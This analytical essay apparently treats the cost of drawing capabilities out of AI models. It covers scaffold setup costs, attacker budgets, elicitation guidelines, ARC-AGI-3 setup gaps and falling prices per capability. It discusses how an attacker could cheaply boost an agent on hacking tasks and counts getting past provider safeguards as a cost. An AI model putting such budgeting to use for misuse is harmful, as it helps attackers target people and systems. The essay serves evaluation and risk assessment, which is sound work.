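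They also miss much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage at all.

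In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity (another way of expressing loss), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (95% range 35% to 75%) would have happened even if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models.

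Models may also differ in how well they use extra tokens. METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that this might be why general capability scores didn't jump along with OpenAI's loss figures, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. If they are right, no single exchange rate between training and running compute, such as Ord's 0.7, will fit every model.

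### Who can afford 10^19 operations?

Counting operations is most useful for finding out why a price has changed, which can't be worked out from the price alone. Suppose a task cost $60 last year and costs $15 now. If the number of operations has halved, better models or methods account for one halving of the price, and the other must come from cheaper hardware, fuller use of the chips or lower margins.

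Counting operations also allows a fair comparison of techniques. If one scaffold needs 10^18 FLOP per success and another needs 10^19, the first uses a tenth of the computation, whatever the provider charges. The count should include failed attempts and leave out arithmetic that caching avoids. Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer has to make it or reveal the model's size.

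A count of operations is much less useful for deciding who can afford a task, because different people pay very different amounts for the same operations. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the seven chip-hours in our example cost $21. A company that already owns idle chips pays for little more than the electricity. Someone who uses a closed model can't buy operations and has to pay the provider's price per token, which could be several times higher.

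A tester who gives an imagined attacker a fixed number of chip-hours has to assume that the attacker can use them. A credit card is enough to rent a chip for seven hours, but running a large open-weight model on several chips takes some skill, and the count of 10^19 operations doesn't include the effort of setting it up.

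## How can the effort of drawing out a capability be counted?

The formula c/p leaves out the cost of setup, which includes the skilled labour and computing that go into scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning before the first useful attempt. Getting past a provider's safeguards is also a cost. Most of this spending happens only once, so it adds less to the cost of each success when the user wants many successes.

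### Setup cost per success

If setup costs F and the user wants n successes, then

cost per success = F / n + c / p

Suppose the fixed cost F is $20,000 and the average running cost per success, c/p, is $200. One success then costs $20,200, while a thousand successes cost $220 each. If the builder publishes the scaffold, F falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

| Successes wanted | Cost of each, building the scaffold | Cost of each, using a published one | Saving |
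|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,200 | $200 | 99% |
| 10 | $2,200 | $200 | 91% |
| 100 | $400 | $200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $220 | $200 | 9% |

Publishing the scaffold helps someone who wants to succeed once far more than it helps a large group that attacks a thousand targets, which gains little. A person with $500 could not have paid for the scaffold. Once it is free, if each attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, $500 buys 250 attempts and a 92% chance of at least one success.

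The new user still has to install the scaffold and learn to use it, so F is never quite zero. But Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it, whereas a company can keep a proprietary model to itself. Goemans and most of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and the others work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They also describe setups that don't spread this way because they combine a model with restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Most people couldn't buy these assets at any realistic price.

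A high setup cost is a barrier only if people can't do the task without the setup. Suppose an agent with no special preparation can do the same task for $1,000 per success. The $20,000 scaffold saves $800 per success, so it pays for itself after 25 successes. Someone who wants only one success would skip the scaffold and pay $1,000. The true cost of a single success is $20,200 only if the unprepared agent almost never succeeds.

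Setup can also fail. If each design costs a team $20,000 and one in four works, the team should expect to spend $80,000 to get a useful scaffold, by the same reasoning that gives c/p. People who copy the successful design don't pay for the failed ones.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Someone with a limited budget has to decide how much of it to spend on setup and how much on attempts. If they have B dollars and spend x of them on setup, their chance of at least one success is

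1 − (1 − p(x))^((B − x) / c)

where p(x) is the success rate per attempt after setup worth x dollars. In this invented example, the budget is $500 and each attempt costs $5.

| Spent on setup | Success rate per attempt | Attempts left | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
| $200 | 2% | 60 | 70% |
| $450 | 4% | 10 | 34% |

A tester who spent the whole budget on attempts would report a 39% chance of success, although dividing the same budget between setup and attempts could raise it to 70%. Spending nearly everything on setup is no better, because too little is left for attempts.

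In an experiment for *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours of computing, priced at less than $36, on an H100, a chip common in data centres. The attacker had an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and no help from experts or stronger models. The test consisted of 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students.

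The original agent's average success rate on a single attempt was 58%. The best way Wei and colleagues found to use the eight hours raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. That would be a success rate of at least 81%, or about 29 tasks instead of 21.

Part of this gain came from having more tries, since the 58% is for one attempt and the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt within the budget succeeded. But an attacker who learned from each failure, even by making very simple changes, did better than one who spent the same budget repeating the same attempt. Testers who only repeat identical runs therefore underestimate what an attacker can achieve with a given budget. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including ones by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none had let the attacker improve the agent. At most, these evaluations had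 varied the number of attempts or the length of each.

The small budget helped most when the attacker could start again after a failure. With only one try, any improvement had to come beforehand, which tended to need more computing. A tester should therefore report the two situations separately, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

The $36 covers only the chips. Wei and colleagues also chose the methods, wrote the software and worked out which option was best, and the wages for that time would have come to far more. Nor does the experiment show that $36 can turn a model into a dangerous hacker, because the tasks were for teenagers and the model was weak by the standards of late 2026. On the other hand, the researchers tried only simple methods, and a real attacker could get outside help. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed test setup can understate a capability by a large margin, but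 weaker evidence about what closing the gap would cost somebody starting from nothing.

### One model, several setups

The clearest recent evidence of how much setup matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple, harmless computer games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with human players. A score of 100% means that it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

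ARC Prize's official list, *Results*, shows a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

More detail is available for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was tested in two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and uses compaction when the history gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both setups at six effort levels, three of which are shown here.

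| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The adapted setup scored higher and cost less at every reasoning level. Even with reasoning switched off, it did far better than the standard setup with reasoning at its maximum, so a user with the standard setup couldn't have closed the gap by paying for more reasoning. The adapted setup lowered running costs, although better setups are often assumed to add expense, mainly because the model no longer had to work out the game afresh at every move.

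OpenAI had found this problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the benchmark's public games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the history when the history grew too long. Two settings that OpenAI already offered its customers fixed both faults, raising the score to 38.3% and cutting output tokens to about a sixth of the earlier number.

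The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better still with the scaffold described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scoring 95.35% on the public games. In this scaffold, the model writes down each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. Zeng and colleagues replayed any game on which the model scored below 80, using a higher effort level, and kept the better result, so the second attempts explain some of the improvement. The games were also open for anyone to study. Even so, a model that had seemed barely able to play came close to the human baseline without any change to its parameters.

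These improvements took very different amounts of work. Switching on two settings takes a customer almost no effort, although someone at OpenAI first had to read the model's attempts to find out what was wrong. Zeng and colleagues had to design a new scaffold. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source scaffold, report a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Anyone can now use their software without paying for its development.

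At the other extreme, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that scored 75.56% with an open-weight model on a single graphics card in nine hours. At the $3 an hour assumed for a chip in the previous section, that is $27 of computing. The running cost was so low because a lot of specialist labour had gone into the setup. Frieder had to compress a model with 176 billion parameters, modify the software that runs it, and train it on records of its own earlier work. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

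The competition also shows how quickly others can use the results of that labour without repeating it. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), all the winning entries are open source and can run without an internet connection.

Like a compute-equivalent gain, the gap between two setups measures how much the better one helps, but it doesn't measure F. A 25-point gap from changing two settings would look the same in a table of scores as a similar gap from a year of engineering, yet a casual user could achieve only the first.

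ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups. The standard one compares models on equal terms, and the adapted one shows how a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. The adapted result is closer to what a tester needs for judging misuse, since an attacker has no reason to use the same setup for every company's models. The gaps between the two results may be smaller on other tasks, because forgetting what it has learned hurts an agent's performance severely in these games, and many hazardous tasks don't let the agent test its ideas so easily.

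### Whose effort should a test represent?

No tester can be sure of having found the most a model can do, because another setup might always do better. Goemans and colleagues call this maximum "an increasingly elusive target". They say developers are shifting to the question "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?"

A tester has to describe the actor before starting the test. The description might be a programmer with no security training, $500, one month and an ordinary account. The test would then measure which tasks such a person can complete and how often. A criminal group with $100,000 and two experienced hackers would need a separate test and would get a different result. The timespan matters because setup takes time as well as money. An attacker who has stolen access to a model may lose it within days, before a complicated scaffold is ready,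 while a government can spend years building one.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a similar idea. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, developers who sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. These methods include fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, tools and adjusting the computing per answer. Developers don't have to sign, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

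"State of the art" and "matching potential misusers" can be different standards. A lone amateur doesn't have state-of-the-art methods, so a test that uses them would overstate what the amateur could do today. It would still be a sensible precaution if the methods are likely to become public.

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for models from 2025. It found relevant details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none for the other five. The details were mostly names of techniques and numbers of attempts. OpenAI, for example, said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but didn't specify in which tests. Google DeepMind came closer to stating a budget for its tests of AI research skills, which compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours of machine time. No entry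 in the comparison includes the amount of human work that went into the setup or identifies which misuser it was meant to match.

The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and write up their results in a common format, including techniques that didn't help. The institute wants these negative results mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work, but they are also necessary for an accurate estimate of F. If researchers recorded only the final, successful scaffold, the estimate would be too low because it would leave out the work spent on techniques that failed.

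The institute also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing access. Goemans and colleagues pose a similar question. But the institute's public summary doesn't quantify these three resources, so an outsider can't tell from it whether "skilled" means a good student or a professional with ten years' experience.

METR (2024) proposed a fixed level of effort in its guidelines for testers, rather than describing an attacker. METR wanted to estimate what someone could get from a model with moderate effort, without making testers do all of that work. Testers start with basic elicitation on practice tasks, then sort the remaining failures by how hard they would be to fix.

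METR sorts an agent's failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures have an easy, general remedy, as when a software bug cuts off the instructions or the agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. Testers should correct these or count the attempt as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious remedy. Testers should try to fix these on the practice tasks but leave any that appear in the final test. The third group covers problems that are easy to fix on one task, but in a way that might do harm on another. Testers may treat these as either spurious or real.

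In terms of the formula, METR assumes that an attacker has already made every easy fix and can't make the hard ones. This assumption saves testers a great deal of work and avoids the worst mistakes. Under METR's guidelines, testers who noticed that a setup was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning would have had to correct it before reporting 13.3%. Testers may stop once they have dealt with the five main causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. But "moderate effort" is the same for every attacker, so the result can't show which attackers have enough resources for the task. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

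The question from Goemans and colleagues is the best of these for deciding who could do harm, because answering it means identifying the resources required. METR's procedure and the institute's record-keeping are more useful for running the test. A tester could combine all three by setting the attacker's budget first, fixing failures that are easy to fix, as METR suggests, and logging every hour and dollar, including those spent on ideas that failed.

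### Pricing human work

An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends 100 hours on a scaffold adds $10,000 to F. That figure overstates the cash cost for an attacker who has the skill and does the work alone, since that person pays nothing. It understates the difficulty for someone without the skill, who may not find an expert willing to help. Reporting money, hours and skill level separately is more informative than a single dollar total, though three figures are harder to compare than one.

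Some of this work is moving from people to models. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. The model built tools for each game, including programs to read the board and plan routes, and wrote small software libraries for longer games. The model in the experiment by Wei and colleagues also produced the improvements without outside help. When a model builds its own tools, part of F moves into c as tokens. Money can then replace skill, so a dollar figure is more complete, but a lack of skill is less of a safeguard than it used to be.

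### Testers and attackers

Testers may be much better at elicitation than the people they are trying to represent. An experienced team knows which ideas are hopeless and may reuse tools from earlier projects, so work that takes it 20 hours could take an amateur 200. Experts told to work with a small budget still have their knowledge.

A developer's testers may get less out of a model than outsiders do. OpenAI knows its own models better than anyone, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings on games where an outside team reached 95.35%. OpenAI was trying to match its ordinary products rather than get the highest possible score, so the gap doesn't show that its testers were less skilled. Still, a developer that had stopped there would have badly underestimated what its customers could do with the model. Thousands of users will try more ideas than any testing team, and some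 have data or equipment that the testers lack.

If testers draw out a capability with $5,000 and 50 hours of work, doing so takes at most that much money and time for people with their skills and tools. A failure is weaker evidence, because someone with a better idea might still succeed with less. METR suggests checking directly by having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's result. If the second team failed, the first result would be more credible, particularly if the second team had different experience and more time.

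### When better techniques arrive later

Even an accurate estimate can become outdated while the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on ARC Prize's list on 9 July 2026, and by the end of the month its score on the public games had risen from 13.3% to over 95%. Anyone who estimated on the day of release how much effort a high score required would have greatly underestimated what users could do three weeks later.

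Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing models after release, watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and try to forecast how far performance could still rise. They expect forecasts to work better for extra computing, which follows regular trends, than for scaffolds, where one new idea can change the result. They also doubt that developers can foresee everything users will get out of a model.

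They consider the objection that the underlying model still sets the limits, since the most impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if setup doesn't raise the highest level anyone can reach, it lets more people reach a dangerous level. Frieder's entry partly supports their reply. With enough preparation, an open-weight model on one graphics card scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did on the standard setup, though perhaps not on the same games. This doesn't show that an old model could catch up on every task, and a model that lacks essential knowledge may gain little from any scaffold.

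METR's own examples show that the boundary between easy and hard fixes can move. In 2024, it listed the difficulty of fitting everything an agent needs from a long task into its context window as a "real" limitation, with no obvious remedy. By July 2026, OpenAI's customers could deal with much of that problem by switching on compaction.

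## Is a given capability getting cheaper while the newest ones get more expensive?

The price of matching a score that some model has already reached has been falling fast, because better setups make existing models cheaper to use and new models often lower the price further. But the price of the best score anyone can get has been rising, because the models that set new records tend to cost more to run than the previous record-holders. A person with $500 benefits from the falling price, but usually has to wait before a new capability becomes affordable.

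### The price of matching an old score

In March 2025, Epoch AI published estimates of how fast the price of matching a given score had fallen on six benchmarks. It took the scores of older models, found the cheapest later models that did at least as well, and compared their prices per million tokens. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its tokens cost $37.50 per million (a blend of the input and output rates). By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million. By Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4 on this benchmark fell 40-fold per year. For other scores, the estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

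The 900-fold rate appears to come from only four models, released within seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold. The price would have fallen 900-fold in a year only if it had kept falling at this pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raised more serious reservations about the 2025 estimate. It ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and it is probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the benchmarks or training them on the questions.

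### Counting the tokens as well

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of a price-comparison site. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each of three benchmarks, they fitted the equation

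log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The middle term accounts for better models costing more, so c measures the yearly change in cost at a given score. If c is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a careful buyer wouldn't choose it.

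| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% range | Price observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The figure for software repairs is very uncertain. Its range includes factors below 1, which would mean that costs rose, so the data are compatible with no progress. This is unfortunate, because software repairs are the closest of the three to the long jobs that agents do.

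Counting tokens lowers the estimate because reasoning models use so many of them. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs one cent. A new model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 5,000 to reason through the same question, so the answer costs half a cent. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the answer has only halved. Gundlach and colleagues give two other reasons their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. Their data start later, after what may have been unusually rapid early price cuts, and include far more models per benchmark.

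Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Competition among the companies that rent out these models should keep margins thin. The cost of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Hardware prices fell about 30% a year, and after adjusting for that, the remaining decline was roughly threefold a year. They attribute it to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include better training data.

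Some of that improvement may come from spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that training a model with 10 to 100 times as much compute can cut the compute needed to run it about tenfold. The user gets a cheaper answer either way, but the developer has to recover the cost of training.

How fast costs fall also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The high price of new capabilities may therefore fall faster than the price of old ones, although each band contains few models.

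Erol and colleagues measured the expected cost per success, with a human expert as the fallback, and also found large differences between tasks. They fitted a curve in which the cost falls toward a floor. The part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME problems, while the total cost fell more slowly. Over a full year, these rates would reduce the part above the floor 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold, but the data cover only about nine months.

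Counting tokens sometimes makes the fall in cost look larger. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. According to Epoch AI, this made the score roughly three times cheaper in eight months, even though each GPT-5.2 token must have cost about three times as much. Judging by token prices alone, the score would have seemed to get more expensive. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the cost of a given capability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year, which matches Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

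### Estimates from the second half of 2026

The most prominent recent estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

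In their example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026) puts the decline at 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the example is far from typical.

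Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower fall in price. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then estimated how the list price of tokens changed from month to month at the same capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year (95% range 10% to 59%).

The list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year in that time. Almost all of the decline in the price of a given capability came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of that decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data.

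| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer in contest mathematics | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2- and 24.5-fold, above a floor |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
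| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, across all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's index covers expensive models as well as cheap ones, while Roodman follows only the cheapest route. This difference explains only part of the gap between their estimates, because even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. More of the gap probably comes from how many tokens the models use, the earlier starting date and the choice of benchmarks.

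Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but couldn't establish whether it had fallen. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, made in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu's data can't be used to test the 13-fold figure either, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's analysis.

The price per token and the cost per task may have diverged in 2026. Zhu's index shows no fall between January and July. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August, reports that measured costs per task fell roughly 30-fold over the previous year and that the decline was speeding up. A blog post is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Zhu's index if newer models do the same work with fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

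For someone who wants one particular task done, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest method, taking into account how many tokens it uses. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman are therefore more useful to that person than the other three.

### Leaked questions and small models

All these estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally capable. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, a cheap new model may score as well as an expensive old one without being as good at anything else. The price of reaching a given score would then fall faster than the price of the capability.

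Zhu's audit gives some idea of how much this could matter. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's capability scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with leakage. Zhu removed those six and recalculated the index using three methods that treat errors in the capability scores differently. With two of the methods, the yearly fall shrank from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%. With the third, Zhu's main method, it shrank from 40% to 29%, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a real change. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

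Leakage isn't the only possible explanation, since models from different years differ in other ways. But the result shows that a few doubtful benchmarks can account for much of a measured decline, even when everyone agrees on which models are better.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, raises a similar doubt. It saves money on tasks like those in the training examples, but Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suspects that below some size a model can't be a capable general agent, however well it is distilled. A hazardous project may be long and unlike anything in a benchmark, so a small model that matches a large one on exam questions could still fail at it.

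The FrontierMath result is harder to explain as a small model imitating a large one, because the cheaper model there had more expensive tokens but needed far fewer of them. The cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates that account for the number of tokens used. This is only one comparison, but I expect the cost of an unfamiliar task to fall at closer to this rate than the 13-fold average, let alone the 725-fold example.

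### What the best results cost

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the record-setting models on each benchmark. The cost of running the record-holder rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though token prices were generally falling. The record-setting models were larger and generated longer reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the cost of the record still rises tenfold. In an extreme case in December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on an early version of the ARC-AGI benchmark.

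Only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, so the yearly rates are rough estimates. The direction of change is clearer. Harder questions can't explain the rise, because the questions stayed the same throughout.

Some of the progress on these benchmarks therefore came from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly rise in scores, first ignoring cost and then holding the cost of a run constant. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain in logit(score) from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress accompanied higher spending. The reduction was smaller on the contest mathematics, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on software repairs, from 1.1 to 0.89. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on these two, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of running it.

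### Ord's hourly costs

Benchmarks with fixed questions can't show how costs change as agents take on longer jobs. Toby Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR had found that the time horizon of the best models was growing exponentially. Ord reasoned that if the cost of reaching those horizons was growing even faster, the newest agents would be getting less competitive with people, and METR's trend would resemble Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible at almost any price.

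Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the time that task takes a person. METR's total spending couldn't serve as the task's cost, because METR runs its agents until their performance levels off, and sometimes well beyond that point. Its note *metrics of model ability* (2026) describes reporting the score at such a plateau as common practice.

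Ord turned instead to a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon, H, against the money allowed per task, C. The hourly cost at any point on the curve is C / H. Ord marks two points on each curve:

- At the sweet spot, C / H is at its lowest. Up to there, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and afterwards by less.
- At the saturation point, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

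Each model's lowest hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The cost was much higher near the limit of what a model could do.

| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

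Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges the weaknesses of the analysis. The chart contains few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and more expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. These two models have some of the longest horizons and highest costs, so correcting their figures could also weaken the trend.

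### A limit on spending and the price of a success

A critic responded to Ord using METR's public data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took completed tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon and divided the cost of each run by what a person would earn for the same task. The typical ratio for recent models was about 3%, and it had not risen from one generation to the next.

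The two calculations divide different things:

Ord: spending limit at which the time horizon reaches H / H

The critic: cost of a successful run on a task of about length H / human pay for that task

GPT-5's successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its measured time horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. The two figures differ because METR calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Above $10, most of GPT-5's additional successes were on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours, and these raised the whole curve. Ord's method therefore in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by the length of a shorter one.

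Ord's figure is still useful as the amount a tester must budget per task to measure a given horizon, but it is a poor estimate of what a two-hour job costs. The critic also recalculated Ord's measure with newer data and got $5 to $59 an hour, depending on the model. By either method, the agents cost less than the $120-an-hour engineer.

The critic's figure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out failures. At a model's 50% time horizon, there is on average one failure for every success, and the user pays for both. If GPT-5's failures cost as much as its successes, the expected cost of one success would be about $2.58. If every failure ran to a $10 limit, it would be $11.29, nearly nine times the critic's figure. (Both sums treat the $1.29 median as an average, which is probably too low, since a few successful runs may be very expensive.)

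Even $11.29 is about 6% of the $180 an engineer would earn for an hour and a half of work. So counting only successes makes the agent look much cheaper than it is, but it is still cheap compared with a person.

It is less clear whether excluding failures affects the trend. The critic repeated the calculation with failures included and again found no upward trend, although the ratio rose for o1 and o3, which spend heavily on failed attempts. But the critic used medians, which hardly change when a minority of failed runs become very expensive, even though the user's total bill rises. Average spending per success for each model would be a better test.

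The critic has better evidence from a test that limits spending in advance. The critic calculated the longest task that a model has a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of human pay. With limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of human pay, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. Rising spending relative to human pay therefore doesn't seem to have driven the progress on METR's tasks. GPQA Diamond may be the exception, since about half of the progress there coincided with higher spending.

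Even if a model's cost stays at a constant share of human pay, the cost per task can rise as the tasks get longer. At 3% of $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs about $7 and a 40-hour task about $144. If the time horizon doubles every three months at that same share, the cost of a task at the horizon rises 16-fold a year. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer can ignore this, because the engineer's cost for those tasks rises at the same rate. But the longest tasks may become too expensive for a person with a fixed $500, even though each hour's worth of human work still costs only $3.60.

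### How long until a small budget is enough?

Suppose a new model makes a task possible for the first time, at an expected cost of $20,000 per success. That cost has to fall 40-fold before someone with $500 can afford it. If it falls by a factor of r each year, that takes ln 40 / ln r years.

| Yearly fall | Time until the task costs $500 |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's token prices) | 7 years |
| 5-fold (low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.3 years |
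| 10-fold (high end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.6 years |
| 13-fold (Roodman's average) | 1.4 years |
| 31-fold (highest scores on GPQA Diamond) | 1.1 years |

The estimates based on token counts all put the wait at between one and two and a half years, a narrower range than the yearly rates might suggest. None of them comes from a hazardous task. The wait would be longer if leaked questions have exaggerated the falls in cost, and shorter if someone published a better scaffold in the meantime.

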